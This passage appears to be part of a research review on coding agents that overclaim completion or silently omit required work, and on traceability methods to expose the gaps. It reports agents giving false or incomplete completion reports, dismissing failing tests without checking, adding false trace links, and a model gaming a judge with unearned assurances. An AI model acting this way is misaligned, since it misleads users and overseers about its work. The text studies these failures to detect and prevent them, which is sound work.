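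These results suggest that users can trust an admission more than a claim of completion. This seems plausible because an agent has little reason to invent a failure, but the evidence is thin. If one in eight admissions were false, a sample of 21 would still contain no false ones about 6% of the time. AI tools also proposed the labels, which the researchers then reviewed. And an admission can be accurate but incomplete. If an agent mentions one missing feature and leaves out four others, checking its admission against the records would find no error.

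A completion claim that passes this check is weak evidence that the product works well. Only three of the 50 creation runs scored above 50 out of 100 on held-out cases, so at least 20 of the 23 reports claiming completion describe agents that scored 50 or less. The records contradicted at most six of those reports, which leaves at least 14 that claimed completion for a poor product without contradicting the records. Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't count held-out failures against a report, because the coding agent never saw those cases.

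The delivered software sometimes reported false results too. In a third group of tasks, coding agents added features to existing agent products. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the finished product misreported its own results when it ran. One documentation agent declared its run complete even though four of its five required types of output were empty. A coding agent that relies on such a message as evidence will repeat the false claim in its own report.

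### Why training may discourage admissions

One of the two explanations Smyth and colleagues offer for the false claims is that graders who see only the final report may score a confident claim of completion higher than an admission of partial work, so training teaches models to make the claim. OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

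The other explanation could hold even if the grader is never misled. If the training tasks are easy, a model may always do the work it reports, so training never separates finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. The difference appears only when a user gives the model a long, tedious task. If this is right, better graders won't help unless training also includes such tasks. OverclaimBench doesn't test either explanation.

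OpenAI has tried rewarding models during training for admitting that they couldn't complete a task. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The study includes no earlier OpenAI models for comparison, so the training may still have helped. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to skipping part of a feasible one.

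### Confessions: a second report with its own reward

OpenAI researchers have also tried to make admissions free of cost. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues describe a method with three steps:

1. The model answers the user's request, and a grader scores the answer as usual.
2. The model then has to write a separate report, called a confession. It lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, both stated and implied, and says whether it met each one and where it was unsure.
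3. A grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

Suppose the agent receives full reward for the importer because it passes the supplied tests. If the agent admits in its ordinary report that XLSX support is missing, a grader may lower that reward. If it admits this in a confession instead, it keeps the full reward for the importer and gets a further reward for honesty. The agent therefore gains nothing by hiding the gap, provided the grader can recognise a dishonest confession.

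Unlike an ordinary report, a confession has to account for every instruction. An agent that left out XLSX must therefore admit it, falsely claim to have delivered it, or leave that instruction off the list. A grader with the original request can spot an instruction missing from the list.

The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tried to provoke it into misbehaving. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases where the model behaved well, so it can't be compared directly with the 80.4% in OverclaimBench. If the model misbehaved in 10% of cases, it failed to confess 44% of the time when it misbehaved, but if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, it failed to confess only 11% of the time. The model often confessed even before the training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly.

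A model can't confess to a failure it hasn't recognised, and the researchers found that this explained most of the missed confessions. Confessions therefore have the same weakness as a requirements checklist such as DeCRIM, because an agent that never thought of simultaneous imports won't mention them. Confessions should work better for the missing XLSX support, since the request names the format and the agent can easily see that it wrote no code for it.

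The tests covered behaviours such as made-up facts, instruction violations and reward hacking, but not the completeness of large software projects. OverclaimBench judged only the ordinary final reports. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking an agent for a confession after its incomplete review and comparing it with the list of files the agent had not opened. This would show how many of the 622 misleading reports left out a gap that the agent would have admitted if asked separately.

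### What the developers' system cards measure

AI companies publish a system card with each new model describing how they tested it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding sessions. Both companies therefore treat false claims of success separately from whether the model can do the work.

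Both labels seem to describe false statements. If the measures don't count silence, a customer could learn little from a low score about how often a model fails to mention missing work, as Grok-4.6 did in OverclaimBench.

General honesty scores don't show how accurately an agent will report what it covered. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, because it more often follows system-prompt instructions to lie. The agents in OverclaimBench misreported their work although nobody had told them to lie. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

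### A report that shows its evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that agents attach four things to each important claim in a completion report. Here is how this could look for the importer's claim that it rejects duplicates:

| Part | Importer example |
|---|---|
| Artefact or version | The import function in the latest commit |
| Conditions checked | One import after another, on Linux |
| Supporting record | The supplied duplicate test passed |
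| Still unverified | Two imports at once; any import on Windows |

Each part guards against a mistake that Yang and colleagues found in real sessions. One agent reported a new release as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of an older version. Naming the version would have exposed this. Another agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied. This meant that the check had run, not that it had found no errors, and a later check did find one. A reader who saw the line next to the claim could have noticed that it didn't support the claim.

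The test conditions matter most for the plugin that "should start normally". The agent had started it in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, but it hung when the user next tried to start it properly. Yang and colleagues' rewritten report keeps the successful test, names the stand-in, and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The user can then see both what the agent achieved and what to try next.

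They recommend the same format for notes one agent leaves for another, with finished work and pending checks in separate lists. This could also help with subagents, because the main agent would receive the subagent's evidence along with its claim.

Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether these proposals change what users decide. Users may not read longer reports. Agents could also fill in the last row with a stock phrase such as "further testing recommended", which is always true and identifies no gap.

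The format also begins with the agent's claims, so, like FaithDetector, it has no place for an obligation that the agent never mentions.

### Rewarding honest reports without rewarding vagueness

Developers who train agents to write better reports have to decide what to reward. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the work fixed, varying only the report, and scoring the work and the report separately. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places on a website, but for a chart button it had only imported the tooltip code without displaying the tooltip. The wording of the three reports below is invented.

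| Report | Credit for the work | False claims | Useful to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I added the tooltip in all seven places." | same | 1 | Hides the missing tooltip |
| "The tooltip works everywhere except the chart button." | same | 0 | Shows what to fix |
| "Some tooltips may not work." | same | 0 | Hides the progress and the fault |

A score that counts only false claims gives the last two reports the same mark. The vague report can't be wrong, so training on this score could produce agents that hedge about everything. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings, including the few that mattered. The score therefore has to reward the agent for identifying what works as well as what doesn't.

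Someone also has to check the claims, and training needs far more checks than people can do by hand. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector could do this, but it misses some unfaithful claims. This is a modest problem when it only checks finished reports. During training, an agent earns more reward for false claims that the detector misses, so such claims may become more common. The detector would then flag fewer and fewer problems, even if the reports were no more honest. Yang and colleagues point to a similar result with Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge without making the predictions more accurate.

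Omissions are easier to check when the tool output shows what the report left out. The judge instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* include a category for errors, timeouts and failed commands that appear in the tool output but not in a summary that claims success. If an agent runs its code on a UTF-16 file and the run fails, a grader could require the report to mention the failure, but an agent can avoid the error by never trying such a file. Training that penalises unreported failures without also rewarding thorough checks could therefore teach agents to run fewer tests.

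## Tracing each requirement to code and tests

Requirement traceability starts from a list of obligations and links each one to its code and tests, whereas a completion report starts from the agent's work. If an obligation has no linked code or tests, either they are missing or nobody has linked them.

### Forward and backward links

A forward link leads from a requirement to the code that implements it or to a test that checks it. Engineers follow forward links to find requirements that have no code or no test. A backward link leads from a piece of code to the requirement it serves. Code without a backward link may be something nobody asked for, or it may meet a real need that is missing from the requirements.

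Software on board aircraft is the best-known example. RTCA, a US standards body, published guidance for it in 2011, called DO-178C. For the more critical software, developers trace requirements to the source code and tests, and back. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests execute. If the tests don't execute some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Standards for cars and medical devices also require traceability, as Schlathölter (2026) notes in *ReqToCode*, and developers must be able to demonstrate the links in an audit.

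### The importer in one row and in ten

How much a trace table can reveal depends on how finely someone has divided the requirement. With a single row, the customer importer looks finished:

| Requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Import customer records | `importer.py` | 4, all passing |

With a row for each obligation, it doesn't. The function and test names here are invented.

| No. | Obligation | Code | Test |
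|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSV in UTF-8 | `read_csv` | `test_csv` |
| 2 | CSV in UTF-16 | none | none |
| 3 | XLSX | none | none |
| 4 | Line breaks inside quoted fields | `split_fields` | `test_line_breaks` |
| 5 | Empty files | `check_not_empty` | none |
| 6 | Linux | `run_linux.sh` | `test_linux` |
| 7 | Windows | none | none |
| 8 | Duplicates rejected | `find_duplicate` | `test_duplicate` |
| 9 | No duplicates when two imports run at once | none | none |
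| 10 | Nothing left behind by an interrupted import | none | none |

Five rows have no code. Row 5 has code but no test, so a later change could break the handling of empty files without anyone noticing.

Backward links can help complete the list of obligations. If the company had written down only the six obligations in its request, `split_fields` and `check_not_empty` would trace to no requirement, and a reviewer who asked what they were for would discover obligations 4 and 5. But this works only for implied obligations that the agent met, so it would not reveal obligations 9 and 10, which have no code.

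Even ten rows may be too few. In SpecBench's database task, for example, a table with one row per clause would also have needed a row for queries that combine clauses.

### A full row for an obligation that the program fails

Now suppose the agent fills in row 9 by linking it to `find_duplicate` and `test_duplicate`. This seems reasonable, since both are about duplicates. But `find_duplicate` is the simple lookup that fails when two imports overlap. Most of the obvious checks on the links would find nothing wrong:

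| Question about row 9 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the linked code exist? | yes |
| Does the linked test run that code? | yes |
| Does the test pass? | yes |
| Does the test fail if someone disables the code? | yes |
| Does the test run two imports at the same time? | no |

The fourth question is the check that Ma and colleagues used on the Angular libraries. It worked there because they wanted to know whether the tests depended on the library's code at all. Here the test does depend on `find_duplicate`, but it imports customers one after another, so it tests obligation 8 and has been linked to the wrong obligation.

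Requiring a test to fail before the obligation is met can catch such a mistake. *FeatureArc* applies this rule to its hidden tests, which had to fail on the reference code before a new behaviour was added and pass afterwards. `test_duplicate` already passes when the importer has only the simple lookup, so it can't show that the importer prevents duplicates from simultaneous imports. A proper test for row 9 would fail until someone added the unique index and handled the resulting error.

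The rule is easy to apply when someone writes the test before the code. Once the code exists, a reviewer can remove the protection and see whether the test fails. Adding a column to the table that describes what each test does also helps. A reader who sees the requirement "two imports at once" next to the test description "imports the same customer twice, one after the other" has a good chance of noticing the mismatch without reading any code.

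### ReqToCode: links that the compiler checks

A trace table in a spreadsheet can go out of date silently, because a developer who deletes a function gets no warning that a requirement depended on it. Schlathölter proposes putting the links in the code:

1. A program reads the requirements from the tool where the team keeps them, such as Jira.
2. It generates a code element for each requirement, containing its title and status.
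3. Developers refer to this element in the code that implements the requirement and in the tests that check it.
4. The compiler verifies that every element they refer to exists.

When a team retires a requirement, its element first produces warnings wherever the code uses it. After a grace period, the element is removed, and any code that still refers to it no longer compiles.

The system also compares dates. In one of Schlathölter's examples, a requirement to validate a sensor's range is expanded on 18 February to include its unit of measurement. The code that refers to this requirement last changed on 29 January, so the system flags it even though it still compiles. Such a warning would be useful for detecting silent scope narrowing, since an agent may implement the original version of a requirement and miss what the user added later.

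The system finds missing work by counting the references to each requirement. In the same example, "Log validation failures" has none in the code or the tests. The importer's report would also show zeros for XLSX and Windows. But these zeros don't stop the build, because the compiler rejects only references to requirements that don't exist. Code with no references also compiles, although Schlathölter writes at one point that it would fail to build. A team that wanted to block incomplete work would have to add its own rule that every requirement needs at least one reference.

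Developers may forget to add a reference to code that meets a requirement. The report then shows a gap where there isn't one, which wastes time but doesn't hide missing work. A false reference is more dangerous:

```java
boolean isDuplicate(Customer c) {
    trace(OBLIGATION_8);
    trace(OBLIGATION_9);
    return database.hasEmail(c.email);
}
```

This compiles, and obligation 9 now has a link to code. Schlathölter acknowledges that a reference doesn't show that the code is correct or complete. A rule against zeros could even make the problem worse, because an agent could satisfy it by adding one line.

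Schlathölter suggests that a language model could look for such cases by judging whether the linked code plausibly meets the requirement. That is easier than searching a whole codebase for the right code, but the paper doesn't test the idea. It also doesn't measure how many gaps ReqToCode finds or how much time it saves. The only practical evidence is that the team behind Ariadne, the working version of ReqToCode, uses it to trace Ariadne's own requirements. Ariadne generates elements for Java, C and C++. Languages such as Python, which don't check names before a program runs, would need additional tools.

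### TraceDev: links from requirement to design to code

In *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents build the links while they build the software. The paper opens with an example of narrowed scope. ChatDev, an older agent system, had to write the part of a tourism application where an agency edits a cultural site's entry. Its code followed the main steps but left out the condition that the agency must have logged in.

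TraceDev starts from a use case, a structured description of how a user and a system interact. One agent puts it into a standard form, another designs the classes and the messages between them, and two more write the code and the tests. A fifth agent, the Validator, then looks for missing links:

1. It splits the use case into items, such as conditions that must hold at the start and steps that the user or system takes.
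2. It asks a language model which parts of the design correspond to each item.
3. It parses the code to see whether each part of the design exists there.
4. It reports any missing links to the agents responsible for the design and code, who can revise their work up to three times.

Chen and colleagues tested TraceDev on use cases from two existing software systems. A language model wrote tests from the use cases and the original code, and the researchers kept only those that the original code passed. The table shows the share of these tests that each agent system's code passed when its agents used Gemini-2.5-Flash.

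| Agent system | Tourism (962 tests) | Education (1,179 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| TraceDev | 53.63% | 56.82% |
| ChatDev | 23.40% | 24.74% |
| MetaGPT | 18.71% | 12.89% |

The comparison doesn't show how much the links contributed, because TraceDev also differs from the other systems in how it designs and tests software. To separate these effects, the researchers removed one agent at a time on the tourism use cases, this time with DeepSeek-V3.2. They also had a model judge whether the code contained the behaviour that each test covered. Without the Validator, the share of tests whose behaviour was present in the code fell from 54.78% to 39.91%, the lowest of any variant. Without the agent that runs tests, the share of tests passed fell from 47.19% to 13.9%. This suggests that the Validator helps agents include more of what the use case asks for, and that running the tests helps make the code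 work.

This is the best evidence in these studies that looking for missing links reduces omissions, but it has two weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote the code and judged what it contained. Removing the Validator also removed up to three rounds of revision, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra revision alone. A fairer comparison would give the agents the same number of rounds with a general instruction to improve the code.

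TraceDev would probably accept the false link in row 9. A language model could easily match "no duplicates when two imports run at once" to a method called `rejectDuplicate` in the design, and the parser would then find that method in the code. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many links were correct. They discuss wrong links that lead to unnecessary changes, but not wrong links that hide missing work. They also left tests out of the link graph, so TraceDev can't show which obligations have no test.

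### Recovering links from finished code

Many users receive software without links between requirements and code, and they may want to add them afterwards. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using GPT-5 to do this on three Java projects with known links: the tourism system from Chen and colleagues' study, a healthcare system and a drone control system.

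In the established method, retrieval, a program picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to a requirement, and the model decides which of them belong to it. If the right file isn't among the 20, the model can't find it. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave a single agent the requirement and the whole codebase. They also used a debate method, in which one agent argued for links, another argued against them, and a third settled the disagreements.

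The researchers also varied the instructions. A cautious prompt asked the model to identify links, while a broad prompt told it to prefer wrong links to missed ones. The table adds up results from all three projects, which have 987 correct links in total.

| Method and prompt | Correct links found | Correct links missed | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cautious | 401 | 586 | 560 |
| Single agent, cautious | 473 | 514 | 700 |
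| Single agent, broad | 788 | 199 | 3,971 |
| Debate, cautious | 571 | 416 | 1,170 |
| Debate, broad | 682 | 305 | 2,380 |

With the broad prompt, the single agent found the most correct links, but it also produced about five wrong links for every correct one. Debate removed many of the wrong links and some of the correct ones.

Banerjee and colleagues care more about missed links than wrong ones. This makes sense for someone who wants to know which files a change might affect, because finding a missed file can mean searching the whole codebase. Wrong links are worse for someone looking for silent gaps, because a wrong link makes the row look full for an obligation that the agent left out, so nobody investigates. If the tool misses every link for an obligation that the agent met, the row looks empty, but a person who investigates will find the code.

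With the broad prompt, the single agent linked each requirement to an average of 19 files. At that rate, it would probably link some files even to a requirement with no code. Of the 246 requirements in the three projects, 27 have no correct links and could be used to test this, but Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often the agents returned an empty list for them. That result would matter most for finding omissions.

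Obligations that affect a whole program are hard to trace by any method. The drone system requires every waypoint to have a longitude, latitude and altitude. This requirement has correct links to 76 files, and the single agent with the cautious prompt found two of them. The importer's obligation to run on Windows may likewise affect many parts of the program, including file paths, text encoding, installation and the handling of interrupted work. If the row for such an obligation links to only one file, that link is weak evidence that the agent has met it.

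The agents also relied on file names and comments to decide what the code did. In the tourism system, a mistranslated comment misstates when a function returns no value, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that such comments can mislead a model. This is a particular problem when a coding agent wrote the comments, because they may repeat any misunderstanding in the code. An agent would probably link a function called `prevent_simultaneous_duplicates` to row 9 regardless of what the function did.

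Banerjee and colleagues provide little evidence on whether users can trust links that agents record for their own work. They cite earlier research which found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests don't always match the changes, but their own experiment tests how well GPT-5 recovers links in existing projects, which is a different task. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in over a third of the completion reports they sampled. Since a recorded link is also a kind of claim in a completion report, this is a good reason to check agents' links, although it doesn't show how many are wrong.

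### Self-tests for every criterion

*FeatureArc* partly tests what happens when agents do link their tests to the whole specification. Ten agents attempted all 263 stages of its 73 tasks, and each stage had a list of acceptance criteria. Three AI judges labelled whether an agent's checks had exercised all, some or none of the criteria. Nobody asked the agents to write a trace table, but an agent that exercises every criterion has done much of the same work.

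Passing self-tests were a weak sign of success. 73.8% of stages ended with them, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Stages whose checks exercised every criterion passed 54.9% of the time, against 42.1% for those whose checks exercised only some. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task, 50.4% of those that had checked every criterion passed, against 38.5% of the others, so easier tasks don't fully explain the difference. But more thorough agents may also be better programmers, so the comparison doesn't show that writing the extra tests would help any given agent by this much.

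Even among stages with checks for every criterion, 45% failed. In 62% of these failures, an earlier stage had already gone wrong without the agent noticing. The agent was checking the new criteria while relying on code that didn't meet the old ones. A trace table for a growing product therefore has to keep its old rows, and someone has to rerun the tests for those rows at each stage.

The researchers also examined 239 stages where this explanation didn't apply. In each, the agent had started from working code, exercised every criterion and passed its own tests, but its code failed the hidden tests. In 54.4% of these stages, the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification. In another 24.3%, it had missed a case or implemented only part of the behaviour.

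For a sample of 60 such stages, a researcher examined the first expectation the code failed to meet. A specification stated it explicitly in 34 stages. It followed from the specifications in 12 and from the existing code in the other 14. Most of these expectations were therefore not obscure. The agents had tests for the general criterion but had missed or misunderstood a detail within it. Splitting the criteria into smaller obligations might have exposed some of these details, but it wouldn't have helped an agent that misread them.

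A compiler could have caught some other failures. Of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests for new behaviour, about 140 (only about a tenth) failed because the agent's code lacked names or types that the tests expected. About three-quarters of the missing names were in the current specification or an earlier one. If a program had generated a check from those specifications, as ReqToCode generates elements from requirements, the agents would have received an error while they could still fix it.

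### Who should write the list

The user knows best what the software is for, but few users could write down all ten of the importer's obligations. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that people often can't state everything they expect until they see an example that gets it wrong. It therefore treats every test or scoring guide as an approximation of what the user wants, and the same is true of a list of obligations.

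The coding agent could write the list with almost no effort, but if it misread a requirement when writing the code, the list would contain the same misreading, as would the agent's own tests.

It is better to have a separate agent draft the list before anyone writes code, and to have the user correct it. The user would read only ten short lines, and seeing "no duplicates when two imports run at once" may remind them that two offices import customers every morning. The second agent may overlook the same things as the first, especially if both run the same model, but it has no design of its own that might influence the list.

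The coding agent also shouldn't be able to delete or reword rows. ReqToCode has a suitable safeguard. It regenerates the code elements from the team's requirements tool and overwrites any changes developers make to them. None of these studies compared lists by different authors, so the argument for this arrangement is based on how omissions arise. Nobody has measured how many omissions it would prevent.

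### Who should check the links

The coding agent is well placed to propose links because it has just written the code, but someone else should check them. For the most critical software, DO-178C likewise requires someone other than the author to do many of the checks.

Another agent can do part of this work, but the results so far suggest that its verdict shouldn't be final. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team built an agent that reads a task and its tests, explores the code, and judges whether the tests match the instructions, which is close to checking the links between requirements and tests. Measured against human labels, five versions of the agent had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 75% and 81% on whether the tests matched the instructions, and between 91% and 95% on whether the instructions were clear. The agent got its best score on matching tests only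 when it also had the original developers' solution, which a user who has just commissioned new software wouldn't have.

In another experiment, the team had agents inspect whole programs and score them against their specifications. A score of 8 or more counted as a pass. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 139 programs, which had an average unit-test score of 0.615. Even the 30 programs it scored 10 averaged only 0.721. An evaluator like this can pick out better programs, which is what the team wanted it for, but a passing score doesn't mean that a program meets every obligation.

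It also matters whether the checker runs the software. The Qwen Team had judges score web pages with a rubric, a list of separately scored qualities such as whether the page works and how it looks. When a judge only read the code, agents in training could raise their scores by writing longer code. This worked less well on a judge that operated the page in a browser. Likewise, someone checking row 9 of the importer's table should start two imports at once, if they can, instead of judging from the code.

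The table should also record each test's result and the evidence for dismissing any failure. In *FeatureArc*, agents ended 367 stages with a failing self-test. In 321 of these, they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their work or said it existed before they started. They checked only 23 of these claims by running the same test on the original code. A reviewer who sees "failure unrelated" in a table should ask for the result of that run.

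### What the links cost to maintain

Cost has long been the main objection to traceability. Schlathölter cites a survey of 55 practitioners in which 80% called it the primary barrier. Schlathölter also cites evidence that developers with up-to-date links maintain software faster and more accurately. Outdated links can mislead them, so an unmaintained table may be worse than no table.

Agents have greatly reduced the work of creating links. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, TraceDev took 385 seconds for each tourism use case, compared with 220 for ChatDev, and processed about 11% more text. In the other three combinations of model and project, it processed less text than ChatDev. Chen and colleagues attribute most of TraceDev's running time to the Validator. A few extra minutes of computing are trivial compared with the time people spend on a review.

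Reviewing the proposed links now takes the most time. Suppose a person needs one minute to check a link. For the three projects in Banerjee and colleagues' study, the single agent with the broad prompt proposed 4,759 links, which would take about 79 hours to check. Debate with the cautious prompt proposed 1,741, which would take about 29 hours, but it missed more than twice as many correct links. A minute is optimistic for a link like the one in row 9, where the reviewer has to understand what the test does.

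Later reviews can be shorter if the tests are good. When an agent in *FeatureArc* passed the hidden tests for new behaviour at every stage, the finished feature failed its final tests in only 7.3% of runs. So a correct row often stays correct for at least a few rounds of changes, and rerunning its tests automatically takes little effort. Reviewers can concentrate on rows where the requirement or the code has changed.

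ReqToCode's date comparison could select those rows, but its rules would need changes. It flags code that is older than its requirement, and also code that has changed since the requirement last did. Taken literally, the second rule flags nearly all code, because developers normally write the code after the requirement. An agent that edits the same files several times a day would also keep triggering the warning, and people would soon stop reading it. Flagging a row only when its linked function has changed and its tests have not run since would produce fewer warnings.

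For a program that will be used only once, even a short table may not be worth making. The importer's table has only ten rows, and a developer could check them in an hour or two. The developer should spend most of that time on rows 9 and 10, because an ordinary trial would reveal a missing file format but probably not what happens when two imports overlap or one stops halfway.
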